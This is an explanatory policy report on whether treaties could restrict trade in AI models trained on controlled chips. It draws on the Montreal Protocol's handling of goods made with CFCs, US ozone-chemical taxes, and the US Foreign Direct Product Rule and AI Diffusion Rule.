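# Restricting trade in AI models because of the chips they were trained on

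## What a restriction on models trained with controlled chips would be

A restriction on models trained with controlled chips is a trade rule by which a country limits the sale or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of the chips its developer used to train it. A controlled chip is an advanced AI processor that, under a national export rule or a treaty, nobody may sell, transfer or rent out without a licence. The United States already has national export controls on such chips, which cover more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

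Chip controls restrict who can get processors, and a rule on models would extend this to the models trained on them. Two older rules outside AI take a similar approach. A clause of the 1987 ozone treaty deals with goods made using CFCs, and under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods because they were produced with US technology or equipment. No AI treaty in force contains a similar provision.

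### From chips to weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Lawyers may want a broader definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes later rounds of adjustment as well as the first large one.

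Training produces a file of final values, called weights. Anyone with this file and a suitable computer can run the model without the chips or data used to train it. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

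The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the correction takes about four more. The estimate leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which usually adds a modest amount.

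"Active" matters because many recent models use only part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any one token, and DeepSeek (2024) reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion of its parameters would produce about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this error could wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 in that category.

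The reported training time provides a second check on the figure. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main part of the training, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Dividing the operations by the hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The closely related H100 can do at most 989 trillion in the common 16-bit format, so the chips would have run at about a third of that peak, which is believable for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the chips actually ran at a smaller share of their capacity. The published numbers are consistent with one another, but they all come from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the compute rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the compute a company reports.

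### The chip, the thing with the chip in it, and the thing made with the chip

A government can control both a chip and products that contain it, such as a server or a rack of servers. Inspection is much the same in either case, because an official can open the box and look for the chip.

A product that contains a controlled input is different from one made with a controlled input that stays at the factory. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, distinguishes goods that contain CFCs from goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

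A trained model is made with chips but does not contain them. The chips that trained it may be in another country or already training something else, and the buyer may run the model on hardware from a different manufacturer. The model is connected to the chips only through its training history. The chips used are one part of a model's training provenance, which also includes the amount of compute, the data and the earlier models that went into it.

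Ansari lists three properties that make computing power attractive to regulators: large training runs need visible infrastructure, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and operations can be counted. Advocates of compute controls prefer them to controls on data, algorithms or trained models for this reason. A rule on models trained with controlled chips is awkward because it is meant to have the same advantages but applies to trained models, which have few of these properties.

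Some cases are borderline. Suppose a foreign company keeps its weights at home, runs them on controlled chips and sells the answers to customers abroad. The customers receive only text, but controlled chips have just produced it. A drafter would probably want to treat this service like the model itself, because otherwise any seller could avoid the rule by never exporting the weights. Ordinary goods are a more remote case, such as a pump designed with the help of such a model. So many firms now use AI that a rule covering the pump would cover much of world trade.

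### Why a treaty would want to reach the model

Suppose the parties to a treaty agree to limit the size of training runs and to sell no AI chips to non-parties. A company in a non-party country that still wants to train a model might buy chips through a front company in a third country, or rent time in a data centre that no party supervises. Ansari points out that export controls alone provide no way to detect diversion through third countries, check what a buyer does after the sale, or stop a restricted customer from getting the same computing power through the cloud. The monitoring schemes described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) have a related weakness, since they depend on preventing chip smuggling.

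The quantities involved are not enormous. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips in less than two months. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a similar number of H100s would cost about $64 million. A company could afford that, but it would be a lot of hardware to smuggle unnoticed.

Without a rule on models, our company can now sell its model in the treaty countries and compete with firms that kept to the limit. Those firms lose customers and have a reason to lobby against the treaty. Governments still deciding whether to join can see that staying out is profitable. Closing the treaty countries' markets to the model would take away some of that profit and make access to those markets a reason to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on this kind of pressure to enforce the regime it proposes.

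The pressure from losing foreign customers may be weak. DeepSeek put the cost of its training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. A developer with a large home market could earn that back without any foreign customers, and a government that wants a model for its army or intelligence service does not need export revenue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-signatory that was well behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal so that signatories could respond in time, but closing their markets would do little in that period.

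A general weakness of the rule is that it takes effect after the model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, concludes that avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards. In a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, a rule on models can therefore only support chip controls. It makes more sense as a way to protect firms that comply and to make membership attractive.

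### Forms the rule could take

"Restricting trade" in a model could mean several things, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Form | What a party would do | Difficulty when the good is a file |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Forbid residents to buy or download the model, or to buy access to it from abroad | A download passes no customs post |
| Export ban | Forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to send the model to other countries | The foreign developer is out of reach unless the party claims jurisdiction abroad |
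| Ban on hosting or commercial use | Forbid cloud companies, app stores and other businesses to run or sell the model | Private users can still run their own copies |
| Duty | Tax licences and subscriptions | Published weights are free, and a percentage of nothing is nothing |
| Labelling | Make sellers declare which chips trained the model | The model stays on sale, and the declaration may be false |

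Of these, the export ban has the closest precedent. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the export of certain model weights in January 2025, but announced that May that it would not enforce it. The ban on hosting and commercial use looks the most practical for open-weight models because it applies to companies, which officials can inspect and fine. It does not cover individuals who run a copy on a home computer, whom customs services could not stop anyway. Scher and colleagues likewise write that preventing people from using models whose weights are already public is not feasible, and their draft treaty restricts large modifications to such models instead.

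A government could also combine these forms, starting with a label and moving to a ban if a seller refuses to declare the training chips or inspectors catch it lying. Officials need to know which chips trained the model under any of these forms, so a duty is milder than a ban but no easier to apply to the right models.

### What existing treaties and drafts contain

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the most prominent treaty on AI. Its drafters included the Council's 46 members, the United States, Canada and Japan. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that six other non-member states also took part. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not regulate trade in models according to the chips they were trained on. Agreements about computing power are much further off. In April 2026 Ansari described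 the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

The closest published proposal is that of Trager and colleagues, who would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole countries for their oversight of AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. A state might have to adopt these bans to be certified, so a government that declined to enforce them would risk its own market access. This is a broad restriction on products, and on its face it would cover the pump. But it depends on which country the AI comes from, so it would allow a model trained entirely on smuggled chips in a certified country and block one trained on lawfully bought chips in an uncertified country.

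The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, is much more detailed about chips. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a line that DeepSeek-V3 would have crossed about threefold. Several of its fifteen articles deal with outsiders:

- Article I has each party assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that signatories have no duty to enforce the prohibition on outsiders themselves.
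- Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties.
- Article XII names trade restrictions and economic sanctions among the steps to try before "Protective Actions", which run from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware.

No article of the draft provides for a restriction on models trained with controlled chips, which would keep outsiders' models from the parties' customers. The commentary on Article VI suggests that parties could go further than the article and bar outsiders from renting chips in party states or using AI models through online interfaces, but this would limit outsiders' access to the parties' own models. Article XII comes nearest to providing for such a restriction, because a party could choose to ban a country's models as its trade restriction. The party would need credible evidence that somebody there was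 working towards superintelligence or imminently intended to, although the draft makes this easier to show by presuming that aim behind any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits. The ban would be a penalty for a particular case and would not give importers a standing test to apply to later models.

### Questions for a drafter

Anyone who wanted to write that test would have to settle the following, roughly in this order.

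1. What became of the ozone treaty's clause on goods made with CFCs, the nearest attempt by an environmental treaty to do the same thing?
2. Which models does the rule cover? The text has to fix the list of chips, the date from which it applies, and the amount of controlled compute (computation done on controlled chips, whether the developer bought, smuggled or rented them) that brings a model within it.
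3. When does a modified model keep its origin? A second company may fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, or merge it with another, or use its answers to train a new one, which is called distillation.
4. Can an inspector tell from the weights alone which chips produced them?
5. If not, what records, inspections or signed statements from the hardware would prove it? Baker and colleagues separate two tasks here: confirming that a declared model came from the declared training, and confirming that no undeclared training took place. Their methods are for runs using thousands of chips over several months. DeepSeek-V3's would be near the bottom of that range, or under it.
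6. How would anyone recognise a restricted model that comes back under a new name after fine-tuning or distillation?
7. Who issues the certificates, and do the schemes that trace diamonds, minerals, timber and goods made with forced labour give reason to trust them?
8. Does world trade law allow a country to turn away a product because of how somebody made it?
9. What can enforcement achieve once copies of the weights are on thousands of computers?
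10. What verdict would the procedure give on DeepSeek's models and other Chinese ones, with the evidence that is public about them, and would the result be worth the trouble?

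## What the ozone treaty tried with goods made using CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. Once released, they rise into the stratosphere and help destroy the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Emissions from all countries mix in the same air, so an increase in one country can cancel cuts in another. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, gives this as the reason for seeking an international agreement, which the United States and 22 other countries signed in Montreal in September 1987.

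Production of ozone-depleting chemicals could have moved to countries that had not signed the treaty, so Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts the parties' trade with non-parties. It covers the chemicals first, then goods. The dates below come from the amended text and apply to Annex A, which lists the main CFCs and the halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals.

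| Paragraph of Article 4 | What each party does about non-parties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban imports of the chemicals | From 1 January 1990 |
| 2 | Ban exports of the chemicals | From 1 January 1993 |
| 3 | Agree on a list of products containing the chemicals, then ban imports of them | List due by 1 January 1992 |
| 4 | Determine whether a ban or restriction on products made with the chemicals, but not containing them, is feasible | Answer due by 1 January 1994 |

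Paragraphs 1 and 2 cover chemicals in bulk. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance leaves out any chemical already inside a manufactured product, unless the product is just a container for moving or storing it. Without paragraph 3, a non-party could have gone on selling CFCs to the parties inside refrigerators. The list that paragraph 3 called for became Annex D. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the negotiations, records two decisions on the annex in *Decisions on restrictions on trade with non-Parties*. A party that objected to the annex did not have to apply the ban.

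Paragraph 4 was much weaker, because it obliged the parties only to decide whether a ban on goods made using CFCs was feasible. If they found that it was, they would draw up another list, and each party that did not object would have a year to ban or restrict the goods on it. Amendments required the same decision for goods made using two further groups of chemicals. For chemicals that came under control later, including the fumigant methyl bromide and the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, Article 4 bans trade in the substance with non-parties but has no clause on goods.

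The article also has an exception that drafters of an AI treaty might want to copy. Under paragraph 8, parties may trade normally with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the controls and it has submitted data to prove it. By 1993, twelve non-parties, including Viet Nam, Lithuania and Suriname, had submitted data in the hope of relief from the trade bans, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993). Like the certification of whole countries that Trager and colleagues propose for AI, this test applies to a country's conduct, so officials don't have to examine each product.

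### Circuit boards washed in solvent

Electronics made paragraph 4 difficult. Soldering leaves a sticky residue on a circuit board, and in the 1980s many factories washed it off with CFC-113. The solvent evaporated into the air at the factory, and the finished board contained little or none of it. Another factory, possibly in another country, might then build the board into a television.

The quantities per item were small. In a US tax table from this period, the assumed amount of CFC-113 is 0.0586 pounds (about 27 grams) for a video cassette recorder, half a pound for the electronics in a car, and nearly 28 pounds for a computer processing unit worth more than $100,000. CFCs damage the ozone layer equally whether they escape at the factory or leak from a refrigerator years later, so there was a good environmental reason to treat products made with CFCs like products containing them. But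 customs officers could find CFCs by inspecting a refrigerator, which wouldn't work for a product whose CFCs had escaped at the factory.

### What the expert panel found

In November 1992 the parties asked their expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, to study whether a ban under paragraph 4 was feasible. UNEP's *Decision IV/27* (1992) set a deadline of 31 March 1993. The panel's findings, dated July 1993, appear in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993).

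The panel first considered how to detect whether a product was made with CFCs. If the product no longer contains the chemical, an official must either find a trace of it or inspect the place where the product was made. The panel thought inspections would be administratively feasible only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated, but under paragraph 4 those governments would have been ones that had chosen to stay out of the treaty.

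A few products did keep traces of CFCs. Officials could screen samples of these with a portable gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a vapour into its components, and some detectors could pick up CFCs at parts per billion. A laboratory could then confirm the result. But countries had not agreed on how to take and test the samples, or on how much residue meant that a product counted as "made with" CFCs. They might also have needed to agree on a legal standard of proof, and some tests would have destroyed the product.

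The panel concluded that it was neither technically nor economically feasible to identify goods made using CFCs when the CFCs had served as solvents for cleaning electronic and metal parts, as agents that keep plastic from sticking to moulds, or as a raw material for other chemicals. It mentioned that the dirt left on a cleaned part might carry a "fingerprint" of the solvent, but it knew of no study that had tried to detect one.

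Choosing which products to test was also a problem. Virtually any product in trade might have a component made with a controlled substance, and the panel saw no way to use product codes to help customs officers pick out the suspect ones.

The last two reasons concerned timing and membership rather than detection. If the parties had decided in November 1993 to draw up a list, they could have adopted it in 1994 at the earliest. It might have entered into force late in 1995, with the import ban a year later. By then, the developed countries' deadline for ending halon production would have passed almost three years earlier, and their CFC deadline would have passed too. Virtually every country with major manufacturing of these goods had already ratified the treaty, and countries that had not already faced bans on the chemicals and on products containing them. The panel suggested that the parties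 consider whether another restriction would add much to the incentive to join.

Membership was growing fast. UNEP counted 122 parties in September 1993, of which 28 had ratified since the previous November. The trade bans may have helped, but the treaty also attracted countries with a fund that paid developing countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. The fund's proposed budget for 1994 to 1996 was $510 million. The membership figures do not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the bans, so the drafters of an AI treaty that copied only the bans should not expect countries to join as quickly.

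### The decision not to ban

A working group of the parties discussed the findings in Geneva at the end of August 1993. UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) says that UNEP's executive director urged the delegates to accept them. Stephen Andersen, one of the panel's chairs, explained that many products kept no trace of the chemicals and that others kept traces that were very hard to detect. The group agreed to recommend against a ban, and the report records no objection.

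Under another agenda item, one delegate raised a related worry. He said his country belonged to a customs union with several developing countries and so could not keep out various products that used CFCs. Another delegate replied that the country had clear options, which other parties had taken. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty wherever a party shares an open border, or an open internet, with a country that does not apply the rule.

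Andersen put the case slightly differently when the parties met in Bangkok that November. According to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), identifying the vast majority of the products was technically impossible, and identifying the rest would be extremely complicated and expensive. The parties accepted this. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they declared a ban or restriction not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals.

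The panel's case rested partly on the difficulty of detection and partly on the small benefit, since few large manufacturing countries remained outside the treaty. The panel had left open the possibility of inspecting factories with the exporters' help, and the treaty's members might have worked harder to get that help if more of those countries had stayed out.

The proposed ban would also have treated identical goods differently, because paragraph 4 applied only to goods from non-parties. The treaty allowed developing countries that joined to delay their controls by ten years, so their factories could lawfully go on washing circuit boards in CFC-113 well after 1996. A customs officer would have had to turn away a board washed in CFC-113 if it came from a non-party, but admit an identical one from a developing country that had joined. The officer would therefore have needed to know where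 a board was washed as well as how.

### When the chemical is found but its source is unclear

The Geneva meeting also dealt with a problem closer to that of AI chips. The treaty was about to end production of new halons in developed countries, but it let users keep buying recycled ones. Gary Taylor, co-chair of the halon committee, told delegates that recycled and new halons could meet the same purity standards and be chemically indistinguishable. According to UNEP, the working group noted that there was no appropriate method for telling them apart.

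CFCs were being phased out, so a test for CFC use would have given the parties most of what they wanted. AI chips are more like halons, because a treaty would still allow licensed companies to train models on controlled chips. A licensed chip does the same arithmetic as a smuggled one of the same type, so a test that identified the type of chip would not show whether its owner had a licence.

### A more hopeful answer for methyl bromide

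In 1997 the panel again considered goods made with a controlled substance, this time methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and exporters use to fumigate harvested crops. Methyl bromide was then the only substance under the treaty without restrictions on trade with non-parties. UNEP's *April 1997 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1997) first examines whether a test could identify goods made with it.

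Most goods grown or protected with methyl bromide contain none of it, though some crops keep detectable amounts for several days after fumigation. Crops from treated soil may have raised levels of bromide, which the gas leaves behind. But natural bromide varies a lot from soil to soil and is high in volcanic areas. Growers can also wash bromide out of treated soil, and a crop may take up bromide from a treatment meant for the previous crop. The panel concluded that raised bromide was an unreliable sign of methyl bromide use.

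In 1993 such a finding had more or less settled the matter. In 1997 the panel went on to list ways of controlling the trade that it did consider feasible:

- a certificate from the shipper or an authority that nobody had used methyl bromide;
- quarantine records showing that the goods had received a different treatment;
- field inspections by national authorities;
- controlled records of methyl bromide sales.

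The most likely explanation for the change is that fumigation is much easier to document than making a television. Fumigation is a single treatment at a known place, quarantine officials often require it anyway, and tomatoes and strawberries alone accounted for about 35 per cent of use. A television has hundreds of parts from many suppliers, any of whom might have used CFCs.

A large training run is closer to the fumigated field in this respect. It happens in one data centre or a few, under one developer, and export licences already create records of chip sales. But those records would not show smuggled chips, and a certificate of non-use is only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge of what was used. The parties never tried these methods on goods under Article 4. They later banned trade in methyl bromide itself with non-parties, but not trade in strawberries grown with it.

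### How the United States taxed the same goods

The United States, meanwhile, was already charging importers for the solvent. Congress had put a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals from 1 January 1990, which made CFC-113 dearer for an American electronics factory, and a companion tax covered imported goods that foreign factories had made with the same chemicals. (Whether trade law permits a charge of this kind is a separate question, which also arises for carbon levies at the border.) *Taxes imposed with respect to ozone-depleting chemicals*, a federal tax regulation, gives the formula for the chemicals, and the tax on imports uses the same one:

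tax = pounds of chemical × base tax per pound × ozone-depletion factor

The last term adjusts for how much damage each chemical does to ozone. The first term is difficult to determine for an import, since the chemical may have evaporated in another country. *Imported taxable products*, a regulation from November 1991, deals with this by first defining what it means to use a chemical in manufacture. The chemical counts if it ends up in the product or the factory releases it into the air while making the product. Any other use counts to the extent that its cost properly belongs to the product. In the regulation's example, a foreign factory cleans printed circuits with a solvent and cools its building with a refrigerant. The solvent counts, but the refrigerant counts only to the extent that its cost belongs to the circuits.

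The importer then works out the weight in one of three ways.

1. The exact method uses the real weight, if the importer has sufficient and reliable information about it. A signed letter from the manufacturer may be enough.
2. The table method uses a default weight from a government list. The default reflects the predominant way of making that kind of product, and it applies whatever chemicals the manufacturer really used.
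3. The value method applies when the importer cannot determine the weight and the table does not give one. The tax is then one per cent of the value of the goods on entry.

The regulation works through a shipment of 100 VCRs that an importer sells in early 1991. The importer has no letter, so the table's 0.0586 pounds of CFC-113 applies to each machine. The base tax that year was $1.37 a pound and the factor for CFC-113 was 0.8:

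0.0586 × 100 × $1.37 × 0.8 = $6.42

That is about six cents a machine. If the manufacturer had sent a letter saying it used half as much solvent, the tax would have been $3.21. If the letter had said it used no ozone-depleting chemicals, there would have been no tax. If the manufacturer had switched to methyl chloroform, another taxed solvent, but sent no letter, the importer would still have owed the full $6.42, calculated as if the solvent were CFC-113.

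If the table had given no weight for VCRs and each machine had entered the country at $200, a price chosen only for illustration, the charge would have been one per cent of $20,000, or $200, which is 31 times as much. Whether anybody bothers to produce evidence therefore depends on the default. A factory with clean methods had little reason to write the letter to save six cents a machine, but it might have done so to save two dollars.

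The table also covered the huge range of goods that had worried the panel. It listed products by customs heading, from cash registers to aircraft, and ended with a general entry that assigned unlisted electronics 0.0004 pounds of CFC-113 per dollar of value. This entry applied to electronic components and to any product in which they made up more than 15 per cent of the cost. At 1991 rates, the tax on $100 of these goods was roughly four cents. Manufacturers and importers could ask for changes to the table if they supplied data.

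The American government had used product codes for this task two years before the panel saw no possibility of doing so. The two positions are compatible. A code can identify goods that factories usually make with CFCs, but it doesn't show how a factory made a particular shipment. That was good enough for a tax of a few cents, but a ban based on the same table would have shut out manufacturers who had already given up the solvent.

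It was reasonable to accept a manufacturer's letter as proof because hardly anyone would forge a document to save six cents. A developer that stood to lose every customer in the treaty countries would have a much stronger motive to lie about its chips.

American law also went beyond taxation. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, requires warning labels on products made with CFCs, as well as on products that contain them. The EPA's January 1993 rule also banned the sale of certain nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs", including most flexible and packaging foams made with them. Banning goods made with CFCs was evidently possible when the ban named a few products and applied to every seller, wherever the goods came from.

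An AI treaty could borrow the idea of a default and let parties presume that any large model from a non-party was trained on controlled chips unless the developer proves otherwise. The presumption would be fair only while most such models were trained that way, and it would be wrong more often as developers adopted other chips.

A duty could also follow the American formula, with FLOP in place of pounds. It would not depend on price, so it would work even for weights released for free. At a hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁹ FLOP, the duty on DeepSeek-V3 would be about $330,000, which a party could collect from the cloud companies that host the model. To estimate the FLOP, an official could read the number of parameters from the published file but would have to rely on the developer, or on a default value, for the number of training tokens.

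### Which obstacles apply to models

- **Traceability:** The circuit board kept no usable trace of the solvent. On its face this obstacle applies in full to a file of weights. Setting a threshold for "made with" is easier, because a treaty can state an amount of compute, but officials would still need a way to measure it.
- **Administrative cost:** This applies in part. Checking one training run should be simpler than checking every supplier of a television's parts. Inspectors would still need help from the developer and its government, and a government that has refused to join has little reason to give it.
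- **Volume of trade:** This mostly falls away if the rule covers only models from very large training runs, which few companies can afford. It returns if the rule also covers every fine-tuned copy, or ordinary goods designed with a model's help.
- **Shrinking number of non-parties:** This does not apply, since an AI treaty would start with few members and might lack a leading AI country for years. A restriction would then have plenty to act on, but it would be aimed at a country with a large market of its own and the means to retaliate.
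- **Timing:** No treaty has set a date for the end of AI chips, so the panel's particular objection does not apply. The slow procedure would still be a problem. The ozone parties would have needed about three years to get from a decision to a ban, while DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months. A list of named models would be out of date before it took effect, so the treaty would have to define the restricted models by general criteria.

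## Defining the restricted model, with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule as a template

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), a family of regulations issued by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extends American export law to some foreign-made goods because of how they are made. It identifies these goods by general criteria instead of listing named products. BIS issued a version for AI models in January 2025, never enforced it, and has since repealed it, but its text is the closest thing treaty drafters have to a ready-made definition of a restricted model.

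### How a foreign direct product rule works

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the reach of US export controls, a foreign product generally comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the most heavily embargoed countries. The FDPR, which applies to products made with American tools, has no percentage threshold. One machine based on American technology can bring a product under US jurisdiction if the factory needs that machine to make it.

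Each version of the FDPR has a product scope and a destination or end-user scope, and most have a knowledge test as well.

- The product scope covers an item if it is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Some versions also limit which kinds of finished item count.
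- The destination scope names countries, and the end-user scope names companies.
- The knowledge test asks whether the seller knows that the item is going to one of them. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately avoids the facts cannot plead ignorance. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags, that sellers should look into.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a processor with an American etching machine, and a company on the end-user list orders it. The processor is then "subject to" US export rules, even if it contains nothing American. This establishes jurisdiction, but separate provisions determine whether the factory needs a licence and how BIS will treat its application.

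The factory's customers may not know which machines it uses. BIS therefore offers a sample certificate in which a supplier declares that an item would fall under one of the rules if it went to a restricted buyer. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a customer should make.

### From Huawei to AI chips

The version of the rule aimed at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, dates from August 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. It applies to companies with a "footnote 1" designation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need special licences. In early February 2022, BIS moved its foreign direct product rules into one section, according to its *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022). Three weeks later it applied the same type of rule to Russia and Belarus. It announced this less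 than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed the Ukrainian border, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The version for advanced AI chips followed in October 2022.

| Version | Foreign-made products it covers | Where or to whom | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, August 2020 | Anything made with the listed technology or equipment | Companies with a footnote 1, anywhere | Yes |
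| Russia and Belarus, February 2022 | Items on the US control list and two extra lists | Two countries, later also occupied Crimea | Yes |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, computers containing them and related technology | China at first, the whole world since January 2025 | Yes, but nearly empty, since every item is going somewhere |
| Model weights, January 2025 | Unpublished weights above a compute threshold | The whole world | No |

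BIS could apply its Huawei rule to a very broad range of products because the rule affected only one group of companies. When BIS extended the chip rule to the whole world, it kept the list of products short. An AI treaty could likewise cover many models from a few named developers, or only the very largest models from every non-party.

The rule's effects have depended on how many suppliers had to cooperate. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's best processors, relied on American equipment and stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Huawei did not get a comparable phone processor from another manufacturer until 2023, when China's SMIC made one. Russia mostly needs ordinary components that many distributors sell, and Western chips have kept reaching it through third countries. Other sanctions were in force at the same time, so it's hard to say how much either result was due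 to the FDPR.

AI chips fall between these cases. Few factories can make them, but many companies resell them or rent them out. In January 2025 BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. In November 2026 it identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Weights are even harder to control, because anyone with a copy can supply them.

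### The rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule rationed AI chips by country and put model weights on the control list for the first time. BIS reasoned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. BIS also considered weights harder to replace than the rest of a model, since developers often publish their designs.

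The new entry was ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is a code on the US control list.) It covered unpublished weights whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A companion provision, section 734.9(l), extended the control to weights made abroad. It worked in steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip with American software or equipment. Under the advanced-computing version of the FDPR, the chip is subject to US rules.
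2. A foreign company installs the chip in a data centre outside the United States. Section 734.9(l) treats the data centre as a plant and the chip as a major component of it.
3. The data centre produces weights that meet the definition in 4E091. These weights are then subject to US rules as well, wherever they go.

The test can be met even if no American company or person is involved. Because it concerns the plant, it covers developers that rent the chips as well as those that own them, whether or not the owner bought the chips lawfully. A company that had followed every rule on chips could still have needed a licence to send its own model abroad.

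The chips do not have to be American brands. The control list defines them by performance, so a Chinese-designed chip could qualify if it was fast enough and its factory used the listed American technology. An official applying the rule to such a chip would have to trace the factory's equipment before examining the model.

BIS required a licence for exports of 4E091 weights to any country. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a presumption of denial for every application. This sounds close to a total ban, but the exemptions were large:

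- **Published weights** needed no licence, whatever their size.
- **Weaker closed models** were free too. The law firm behind Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a closed model escaped control if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if it was above 10²⁶.
- **Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories** could use a licence exception called AIA to send weights anywhere except to countries under a US arms embargo.
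- **Access over the internet** faced no new restrictions, so a developer could still sell a model's answers to foreign customers.

The AIA exception made the rule work rather like the ozone treaty's article on non-parties. A French company could have trained a closed model on controlled chips and sent the weights to Brazil without applying for a licence, while an Indian company doing the same with identical chips would have needed one and could have expected a refusal.

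Section 734.9(l) also covered modified models. According to a note in the text, controlled foreign weights include those that somebody has trained further or changed by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". (Quantisation stores the weights with less precision to make the file smaller.) The note leaves open how much a model must change before it counts as a new one, and what happens if a developer does the main training on uncontrolled chips and only the fine-tuning on controlled ones.

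### Why published weights were exempt

BIS said it exempted published weights because that was its general practice and because it wanted to address only the most serious risks at the frontier while leaving most AI technology alone. The general practice long predates AI. Under Part 734, software and technology fall outside export controls once someone has made them publicly available without limits on further distribution, for instance by posting them on the internet.

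Closed models weaker than the best open model are exempt because blocking their export achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better one. But this means that one strong open release, possibly from the country the rule is aimed at, exempts every weaker closed model.

A government can make exceptions to its rule on published material. Part 734 controls files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make the frame or receiver of a gun, even after somebody has posted them online. BIS could presumably have treated dangerous weights the same way. Such an exception lets officials act against people who post or pass on the files, but it does not remove copies already downloaded.

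### What stands in law in late 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it.

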